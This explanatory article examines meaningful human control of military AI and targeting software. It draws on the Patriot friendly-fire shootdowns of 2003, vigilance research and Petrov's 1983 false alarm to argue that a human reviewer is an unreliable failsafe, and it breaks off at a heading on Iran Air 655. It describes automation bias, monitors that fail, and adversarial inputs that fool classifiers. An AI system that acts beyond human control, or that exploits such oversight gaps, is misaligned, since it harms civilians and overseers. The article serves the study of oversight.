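# Meaningful human control of military AI, and why a person cannot be the only failsafe

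## What human control means and what a failsafe has to do

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time, influence and responsibility over a weapon's use for their control to be more than formal. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons that pick their own targets, but the problem is now wider because armed forces also use software to sort intelligence, rank targets and propose strikes. Governments and companies tend to answer worries about these systems by saying that a person will make the final decision.

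People who give that answer usually promise that a human being will stay in charge of killing and answer for it. They also promise that the human will work as a failsafe, meaning a safeguard that prevents harm when another part of the system fails. Engineers often use the word for devices that need nobody's attention. A railway air brake, for example, clamps on when its hose loses pressure, whether or not the driver has noticed. But a human reviewer has to spot the fault, believe it is real and act on it, and whether they do depends heavily on the conditions of the job.

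### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The paper responded to confusion in British policy. In March 2013 a minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought that letting an aircraft fire this way could be entirely legal, provided the system assessed the legal principles properly.

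Both statements can be true if "human control" means little enough. As Article 36 observed, nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so a pledge of human control alone rules out almost nothing. The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The word "individual" matters as much as "meaningful" because, in the group's view, control lapses once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each needed a separate, timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

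That November the group sent a memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013), to diplomats in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its best-known example is a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. The memo also discusses sensor-fused munitions, which already existed. A commander chooses an area, and the munition searches it for a match, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first object that fits, which could also be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander can't intervene after launch, so control depends on keeping the area small enough and the time short enough to know what else is there. Human Rights Watch (2013) used the new phrase at the same Geneva meeting, calling for meaningful human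 control over all "targeting and kill decisions".

Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) more or less agreed. The word marks a threshold that states still have to define, and rivals such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same gap. Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State, and Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, then tried to fill some of it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, begin from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they reach four conditions:

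- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A human acts in good time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Reliability includes failing gracefully, since all tools break. Transparency means that an ordinary user in the field can understand the system, which is a harder test than whether its designers can. Timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", which allows for machines that run faster than people can follow.

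Roff and Moyes also tie control to the "attack" as a unit of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law requires the humans who plan or decide upon an attack to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A general who approves a broad campaign has therefore not exercised control over each attack within it. Roff and Moyes leave open how much predictability or information is sufficient, as a political choice.

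### Weapons that fire and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe how errors lead to harm in each case. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can immediately carry out a lethal strike, while the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

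An autonomous weapon operates during a mission, but decision-support software can also shape the goals, the target list and the choice of weapon long before the mission starts. By the time anyone reviews an error, it may be old and may already have affected later decisions.

Decision support systems look safer mostly because a person decides between the recommendation and the strike. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this role can shrink until the person is a passive approver. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a 2025 submission to the UN, accepts that such tools may help to reduce civilian harm, but only if armed forces use them to support human decisions rather than to hinder or replace them. Article 36 invented the fire-button operator in 2013 for an argument about autonomous weapons, but someone who approves whatever a computer flags is really using a decision support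 system, and using it badly.

Officials and engineers often describe a person as being "in the loop" or "on the loop" of a weapon system. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. If the person falls asleep, an attack that needs their approval doesn't take place, but one they are only supervising goes ahead. Under the Pentagon's definition, given in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon counts as autonomous even when an operator supervises it and can override it.

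The same hardware can have an operator in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which the American defence company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive indicated that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts that person in the loop.

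Neither preposition specifies how good the control is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the whole metaphor is misleading. In everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" means giving them information without expecting them to act, whereas in an engineer's control loop, instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. A supplier can use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they can only watch. The paper's criticism is mainly of civilian decision systems, but it applies at least as strongly to military targeting systems.

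### Three jobs for one person

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find three reasons in the debate for requiring human control, and each gives the human a different role.

As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing excessive damage. Machine-learning systems make errors that people do not. In adversarial tests, which feed a system inputs chosen to fool it, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon with a better overall record than a soldier's could therefore make a disastrous mistake that a human would have spotted. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can meet their legal duty to take all feasible precautions if they remove the human check. The argument is weak, however, in assuming that a human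 who is present would spot the mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves concede that, as offensive weapons get faster, a supervisor on the loop may be left with only the illusion of control.

The person's role as an "accountability attractor" is to ensure that somebody can face trial if the attack is a crime. Criminal responsibility for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon behaves bizarrely, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the official who reviewed the weapon can all plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable because a conscientious commander deploys such a weapon only where the conditions for permissible harm hold, and a commander who deploys it elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this assumes the commander can predict how the weapon will behave, which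 is doubtful in a crowded and fast-changing battle.

The role of "moral agency enactor" rests on the claim that a decision to take a life must be someone's decision, a concern separate from error or punishment. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks "there is no one who decides", and that this absence is itself disrespectful to the person killed. Burri disagrees here too, saying that a robot following its algorithms shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this comparison reduces a moral choice about a human life to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

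These arguments are separate, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others. If experiments showed that reviewers miss nearly all of a system's mistakes, that would defeat the case for relying on them as failsafes, but it wouldn't show that nobody has to answer for an attack or that a machine may decide who dies. Similarly, a weapon that never hit a wrong target would still face Sparrow's objection. Problems arise when someone uses the argument for one role to support another. For example, a ministry might keep an officer at the console to carry legal responsibility, then cite the officer's presence as evidence that civilians are safe.

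A person's responsibility is partly tied to their ability to act as a failsafe. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that people are morally responsible for averting a risk only if they can affect it, know enough about it and are in command of their own actions. A failsafe needs the same things, so blame depends on why it failed. A reviewer who had the facts and the time but did not look is still to blame, while one who had a few seconds and a single screen has a decent excuse, and at least part of the blame should pass to whoever arranged the work that way. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the worst case, in which an organisation gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

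### What a person needs to catch an error

Roff and Moyes wrote about control in general, while Sterz and colleagues ask when a human overseer actually reduces risk. They give four conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing what is going on and what would help), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues break the task into steps: signs of a fault must be available, the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly, the overseer must be able to act, and a suitable action must exist. For someone who reviews a military system, these lists amount to five needs: time, independent information, an understanding of the system, the authority to refuse, and a working means to intervene.

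Time comes first only because a lack of it undermines the other conditions. With a few seconds to respond to a warning, a person may not learn enough to judge it, and if the override is available for only a split second, they may not reach the button. No minimum applies to every case. Sterz and colleagues count it as real control when a factory worker hits the stop button because a robot is about to injure someone, since the danger is obvious. A doubtful identification from sensor data takes longer to judge. Long periods with nothing to do also weaken control, because someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that almost never go wrong will let their mind wander.

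Independent information is evidence that does not come from the machine under review. Roff and Moyes ask for accurate information, which is not quite enough. A reviewer who sees only the system's output has nothing to check it against, however clearly it is displayed. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, and both the targeting software and the officer rely on it, the officer's check will not reveal the mistake. This is a common-source error, which passes several checks because they all rely on the same faulty data or assumption.

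Seeing the machine's answer can also make a reviewer's judgment less independent. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the machine's answer only after the person has formed a view. That takes longer, which makes it harder to give the reviewer enough time.

Understanding the system means knowing what it reacts to and where it tends to go wrong. A commander who fires a sensor-fused munition needs to know that it responds to engine heat and could therefore hit a bus. Nobody needs perfect knowledge of the software, and a general explanation of how it works may not help much. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations of AI outputs do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. Training people on a system's known errors looks more promising because it can make them better at recognising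 those errors on the job, though the evidence for such measures is inconsistent.

No list explicitly names the authority to refuse, but Gaube and colleagues include both authority and willingness in what they call oversight capability. Willingness is harder to secure than formal permission, and they point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers who must file a report each time they override the system may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they will have no good explanation. An accountability rule meant to encourage care can therefore discourage overrides. These problems would probably be worse in an armed force, because of its ranks and its pressure to find targets to attack.

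Finally, a person's refusal has to affect what the system does. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or an office where nobody considers the overseer's objections. They distinguish these from options that are merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. For a person in the loop, withholding approval may be enough. A person on the loop needs a link to the weapon that works under jamming and an abort command that takes effect before impact. Some munitions have neither.

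Meeting one need especially well does not make up for failing to meet another. An analyst with an hour and excellent imagery is not a failsafe without the power to stop the strike. All five needs are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough will differ between a missile battery under attack and a strike planned over a week. They also leave out motivation, which equipment cannot supply. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to want to reduce the risk, and a bored or hostile reviewer may not. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) offers some hope that more satisfying work would help, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with ill intent.

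### The arithmetic of a backstop

How much safety does a reviewer add? Suppose a system makes N recommendations and a share e of them are wrong. That gives N × e errors. If the reviewer catches each error with probability c, then on average

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 20 through, while one who catches 10% lets 45 through. The two arrangements look identical on an organisation chart because a human approves every strike in both.

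A second reviewer only matters for errors that the first one missed, so the figure to use is the share of those that the second catches. If that share is also 60%, as it would be if the two reviewers were equally good and worked independently, the 20 remaining errors fall to 8. But when both people look at the same screen, have had the same training and trust the same database, they will tend to miss the same errors. If the second reviewer catches only 15% of the remaining errors, 17 still get through, and if the second catches none, all 20 do. Multiplying (1 − c) by itself for every extra reviewer treats the reviews as independent, which will make almost any approval chain look safe.

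Changes in N or e can also change c. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or to miss what it misses despite available evidence against it, becomes especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to direct attention elsewhere. If engineers halve the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the reviewer relaxes so much that c drops from 60% to 20%, the system makes 25 errors and 20 get through, the same number as before. Higher volume can also lower c. If recommendations double to 2,000 at the original error rate with no added staff, and the shorter time per case cuts c to 30%, 70 errors get through instead of 20.

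In real operations c is hard to observe, since a missed error may look like a successful review until someone investigates the aftermath. One way to estimate it is to plant known errors in exercises and count how many the reviewers find. Without such a test, any claim that human review makes a system safe depends on an unknown value of c.

A high c can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. People sometimes reject correct recommendations because they distrust the system or are too confident in their own judgement, and the formula above ignores this. Of the 1,000 invented recommendations, 950 are right, so a reviewer who wrongly refuses 4% of those rejects 38 good recommendations. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. With the same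 cues, a reviewer who steps in on less evidence catches more errors but also refuses more correct outputs. A warier reviewer might let only 10 errors through while rejecting 95 good recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm done by a wrong refusal, which may lead to another look at the evidence when a strike is planned days ahead, but may kill people on the ground when an air-defence operator refuses to engage a real missile.

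## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But US batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

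Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. This is a form of supervisory control, in which automation does the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Much of what the public knows about how crews used these modes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun.

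### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, just starting its descent. Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they fly, and the descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery.

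The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The station received no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew launched a Patriot missile, which killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

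IFF had failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments would not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and it lacked complete information about the aircraft around it. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the software fired without the crew.

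Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The RAF inquiry put it at about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. That includes the missile's flight, so it may be compatible with the RAF figure. The RAF figure is probably the best estimate, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

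### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. In Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a US Central Command spokesman said that everyone involved had acted according to their training. The Defense Science Board later said that the attackers had believed the battery was an enemy one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, but neither official account mentions this.

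By then, pilots were afraid of Patriot. An article on the website Trench Art, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes aircrews making violent evasive manoeuvres and frantic radio calls to get batteries to break their radar lock. One F-16 pilot had no regrets about the damaged radar: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the software could then stay in automatic mode but could not engage a target until someone returned a launcher to ready.

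On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported a missile to its command centre. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. The command centre designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

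The officer directing the engagement from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer only meant to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. White died, and his wingman survived. According to Central Command's summary, as reported by the Washington Post, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's version of the order.

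Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. In his account, the Patriot missile flew towards that track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Riggs reports, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. If Hawley is right, the agreement between the batteries was probably a common-source error, with interference producing the same false track on more than one screen. Adding a second battery and a command centre would then have made the crews more confident without providing much more evidence.

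Riggs's sources also describe a battery about 100 miles to the south, where the other F/A-18 had suddenly changed from an unknown target to a missile symbol. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had time to look at the flight data first, and they held their fire. The crew near the front had access to the same kind of data, including the target's speed, which could have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but its missiles launched before anyone checked.

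Nobody in the battery that shot down the Tornado was punished. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed procedure when they fired. Central Command also said that no discipline was warranted over the F/A-18, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators had found violations of launch procedure. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

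### What the investigators blamed

Most of the eight contributory factors identified by the British inquiry were in place before the crew had their minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, though they could have been limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Planners had drawn up return routes without considering where the Patriots were. The soldiers were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms, and their doctrine was to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The remaining factors were the missing communications link, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and misleading instructions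 to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and found three shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Second, air-defence systems that were supposed to share data often did not, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile.

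With that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can produce unreliable alarms. If Patriot hypothetically misclassified one friendly sortie in every 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on the screens would be friendly aircraft. In reality, two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the system would have had little sense of these odds, because it knew how good Patriot was at hitting missiles but not how often a target labeled as a missile was something else.

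Hawley traced the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic to hit at that altitude, and people would tolerate a lot of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among ambiguous tracks that its rules handled badly. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement, and Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War convinced the Army that automatic mode worked.

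After that war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Hawley's 2007 review calls the result automation misuse, specifically automation bias, but puts most of the blame on the designers, trainers and commanders who had encouraged it for years. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

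All three inquiries criticise how crews were trained to trust the system, and they differ mainly in how far back they look. Hawley's account explains the most but is the hardest to test, because a culture of trust could be blamed for almost any bad engagement. The British findings are narrower and easier to check. A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the classification.

### Why monitoring is hard

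In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists had been working on the first part of that problem since the Second World War, when the RAF worried that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each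 later half hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided most of the decline.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice after months of watching. Taking over is also likely to be harder than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its examples come mainly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

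Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do so faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because people seldom need to step in. After 1991, the Army instead invested less in training Patriot crews. Hawley came to believe that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

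It is less clear how much of this explains the three deaths. Mackworth's volunteers missed real signals, whereas the Patriot crews believed false ones. Nothing in the inquiries suggests that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was dozing. It noticed the symbol, the IFF query went out, and it acted within its rules. According to Riggs, the soldiers in White's case had been seeing phantom missiles for weeks, so boredom is not an obvious explanation either. The vigilance decrement probably matters more for what a crew knows when the alarm appears. Operators who have not been following the air traffic have to work out what is around them and judge the target in the same minute. Bainbridge's argument fits the Patriot case better because it also covers operators who are fully alert.

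### Could ordinary fixes have prevented the deaths?

One can object that the shootdowns need no psychological explanation. A working transponder would have saved Main and Williams, and the unencrypted codes, tighter classification criteria or a rule to wait a few more seconds probably would have too. In White's case, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A crew that knew about the problem and had orders to check a target's speed before readying a launcher might well have held its fire, as the battery to the south did.

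The objection is largely right about these particular deaths, but it gives less support to the idea that a better-trained person could have served as the failsafe. Transponders, codes and data links don't depend on anyone watching a screen more carefully. A transponder prevents the false alarm from reaching the crew, and codes and data links supply the independent information that a reviewer needs.

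Firing rules can also create new problems. The standby rule was a sensible precaution after the Tornado, but it turned "ready" into a command to fire, and according to Hawley that confusion led directly to White's death. After the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission and get an answer. Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that the Army was lucky Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

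### What the Army changed

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a proper control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators using this setting must explicitly consent to each engagement, which puts them back in the loop. The Army also changed the chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions, and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. It planned a fire coordination centre at battalion level because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement.

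Hawley's team watched a unit train with new software and the new centre in 2005 and 2006, then took part in the operational test. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" and resembled those of 2003. Testers sometimes rewrote the scenarios to work around what the crews could not do. The request to release the software to the Army nevertheless played down the human problems.

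Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school had more success with a trial in which expert instructors took soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice instead of routine drills. Units became able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. It also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they could become experts, which Hawley says takes several years of full-time work.

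By 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right, perhaps the most important change. But training was not much longer than before, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. For about 20 years, US rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. Hawley wrote that, in practice, people claimed to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He judged it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect people to exercise reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system.

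The same kind of mistake happened at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during a period of heavy Houthi missile attacks. Its crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a voice on the radio had to tell the Americans to stop shooting. The Navy relieved the ship's captain the following month.

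Hawley would reserve automatic mode for attacks in which dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insist on approving every shot in such an attack may be overwhelmed, and people on the ground will die as a result. He would have crews study difficult cases to learn when to trust the system, and he would test soldiers and software together while engineers can still change the design.

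## Two Cold War decisions: the 1983 false alarm and Iran Air 655

The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted software that was wrong. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a satellite warning was false, and people still cite him as proof that a human should have the last word. But human judgment failed in July 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, misread a radar system that was working properly and shot down the airliner Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board.

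### The satellite warning of September 1983

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at an early-warning bunker near Moscow. His job was to check any launch warning from Soviet satellites before it went to the main early-warning command centre. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that detected the launch itself might double that time. The Soviet Union had added them to its command system only that year.

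A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch, the missile fields in Montana and the sun had lined up, and Forden and colleagues think high clouds reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor to imitate a rocket's exhaust. As more clouds caught the sun, more launches appeared. All five warnings therefore had the same source of error.

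Petrov had several reasons for doubt. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five. Each alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he found it suspicious that the alerts had passed them all so cleanly. Other operators told him they could see no missiles, although under protocol they were a support service and he had to rely on the computer.

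The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because by Forden and colleagues' figures, real missiles would not have appeared on radar for about the first 15 minutes. Petrov's best evidence was his knowledge of American strategy, which did not come from the sensors.

No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay left his leaders less time to respond. He reported a false alarm without being sure it was one. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in an interview that the Los Angeles Times published as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). By his account, he was convinced only after another 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

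### How much depended on Petrov

Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", while the BBC's article says both that he kept the alarm from his superiors and that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. The phone call is more likely. It appears in his later interviews, and silence would not have contained the alarm if the system had already sent it to the General Staff, as Forden and colleagues suspect.

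The larger dispute is whether Petrov prevented a war. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article and is now at the UN's disarmament research institute, disagrees. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), he points out that Petrov was several layers down the chain of command and could neither approve a launch nor stop one. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation.

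Podvig and Dvorkin disagree about what the leaders would have waited for, but both know the system well, and their accounts make it hard to believe that Petrov alone kept a false alarm from starting a nuclear war. However, they are describing procedure. Soviet leaders seem to have feared a surprise attack in the autumn of 1983, and nobody can be sure how they would have treated an alarm that their own duty officer had confirmed. Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision took courage, because the military was proud of having computers make the assessment.

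The military reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields. With two very different viewing angles, at least one would always be free of reflections.

American officers already had something like a second view when they faced false alarms of their own in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes two sets of displays in their lower-level command centres. One showed data directly from some of the sensors, and the other showed an analysis of all the sensor data by NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command. If NORAD's computers reported missiles that the sensors had not picked up, a duty officer might notice.

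### Seven minutes over the Gulf

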